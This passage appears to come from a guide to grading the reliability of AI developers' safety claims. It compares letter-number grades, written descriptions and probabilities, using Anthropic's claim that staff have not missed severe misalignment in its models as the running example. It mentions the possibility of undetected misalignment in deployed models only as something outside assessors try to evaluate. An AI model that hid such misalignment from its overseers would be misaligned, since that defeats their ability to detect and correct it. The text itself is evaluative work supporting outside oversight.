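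Counting one weakness twice is hard to spot because each deduction looks reasonable. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds on a claim, and a good test would have a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise belief to 80%. Staff made little effort to elicit the model's best performance, so the assessor halves the ratio to 2, which gives a belief of 67%. If the assessor halves it again because "outsiders can't tell what a better test would have found", the ratio is 1 and belief returns to 50%, as if the test had never been run. Assessors can catch this error by checking whether the same fact appears in different words on two lines of the record. They should enter it only on the line where it arises.

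Grades also go out of date when the company releases a newer model or changes its definitions. Anthropic's August report used new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz says the new weapons threshold covers only whether a model could replace scarce human experts and leaves out other routes. "The model has not crossed our threshold" therefore meant something different in August than in February, so an assessor can't apply the February grade to the August claim.

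When a developer lists on the stock market, the motive line needs rewriting, with separate adjustments for interviews and filings. Anthropic now has public shareholders to please, which is a reason to trust its executives' optimistic interviews a little less. There is also reason to trust the factual statements in its filings a little more, because the company now faces much heavier penalties for misleading investors.

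### Letters, words and probabilities

Grades such as C3 are quick to write and easy to sort. An assessor with 200 records needs only seconds to find every claim with a 6, and can then see which matter enough to pursue. But a reader can't learn from C3 alone why the claim got a C or a 3, and nobody can do arithmetic with it.

For the misalignment claim, most readers would learn more from a written description than from the grade C3, because a description can give the reasons. It might read: "Outside reviewers think Anthropic is probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but the evidence that they are aligned is weak."

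Words can mislead too, because people attach different odds to them. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. US intelligence standards now define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. Anthropic says it is "very unlikely" that its staff have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. If it used the words as intelligence analysts do, the chance could be as high as 20%. Anthropic may mean a much smaller chance, but readers can't tell.

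Probabilities avoid this, and they let assessors learn how good their judgement is. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it wasn't, so lower scores are better. An assessor who gives ten claims an 80% chance each, eight of which prove true, gets an average of 0.16. One who always says 50% gets 0.25. Precise probabilities also carry information that broad categories lose. When Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into the categories that analysts' words express, the forecasts became less accurate.

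Expressing a grade as a probability can make a guess look like a measurement. For the closed briefing, any figure would mostly reflect what the assessor believed beforehand. Probabilities also work badly for a claim that is itself about a small probability. A year without a catastrophe hardly shows whether the risk was 0.1% or 5%.

It works better to forecast something that people will be able to observe. For the misalignment claim, the forecast could be "by the end of 2027, Anthropic or an outside reviewer will report that Mythos 5 or Model 2 had a severe misalignment that staff did not know about in August 2026". The assessor who chose a 2 might put this at 10%, and the one who chose a 3 at 30%. They would then know how much they disagree, and the outcome would give them some evidence about who was closer.

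So an assessor can use all three: the letter and number for filing, a sentence or two of description for the reader, and a probability whenever the claim has a definite outcome. If there is room for only one, the description is safest.

Critics of NATO's scale mainly object that its terms are vague and that users let one mark influence the other. "Usually reliable" could mean right 60% of the time or 95%. In Samet's test of US Army captains, about three-quarters treated the two marks as highly correlated, so for those officers the second mark added little to the first.

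Some correlation is correct, because if a source's claims usually turn out to be true, the next one probably will too. The mistake is to judge the claim by that record alone, without examining its content. Choosing the number first and writing down the evidence for it makes this mistake easier to avoid and easier for a colleague to catch.

A team can fix vagueness more directly, by defining the letters. A B could require at least ten checked claims of the same type, of which at least eight held. The definition would be arbitrary, but everyone would mean the same thing by a B. It would also turn most developers' letters into Fs, including the C for Anthropic's risk conclusions, because outsiders have properly checked so few claims of that type. Some teams will find that too strict to be useful and keep a looser standard. Either way, teams can test their definitions by having two people grade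 the same 20 claims separately, then rewriting the definitions that caused the largest disagreements.
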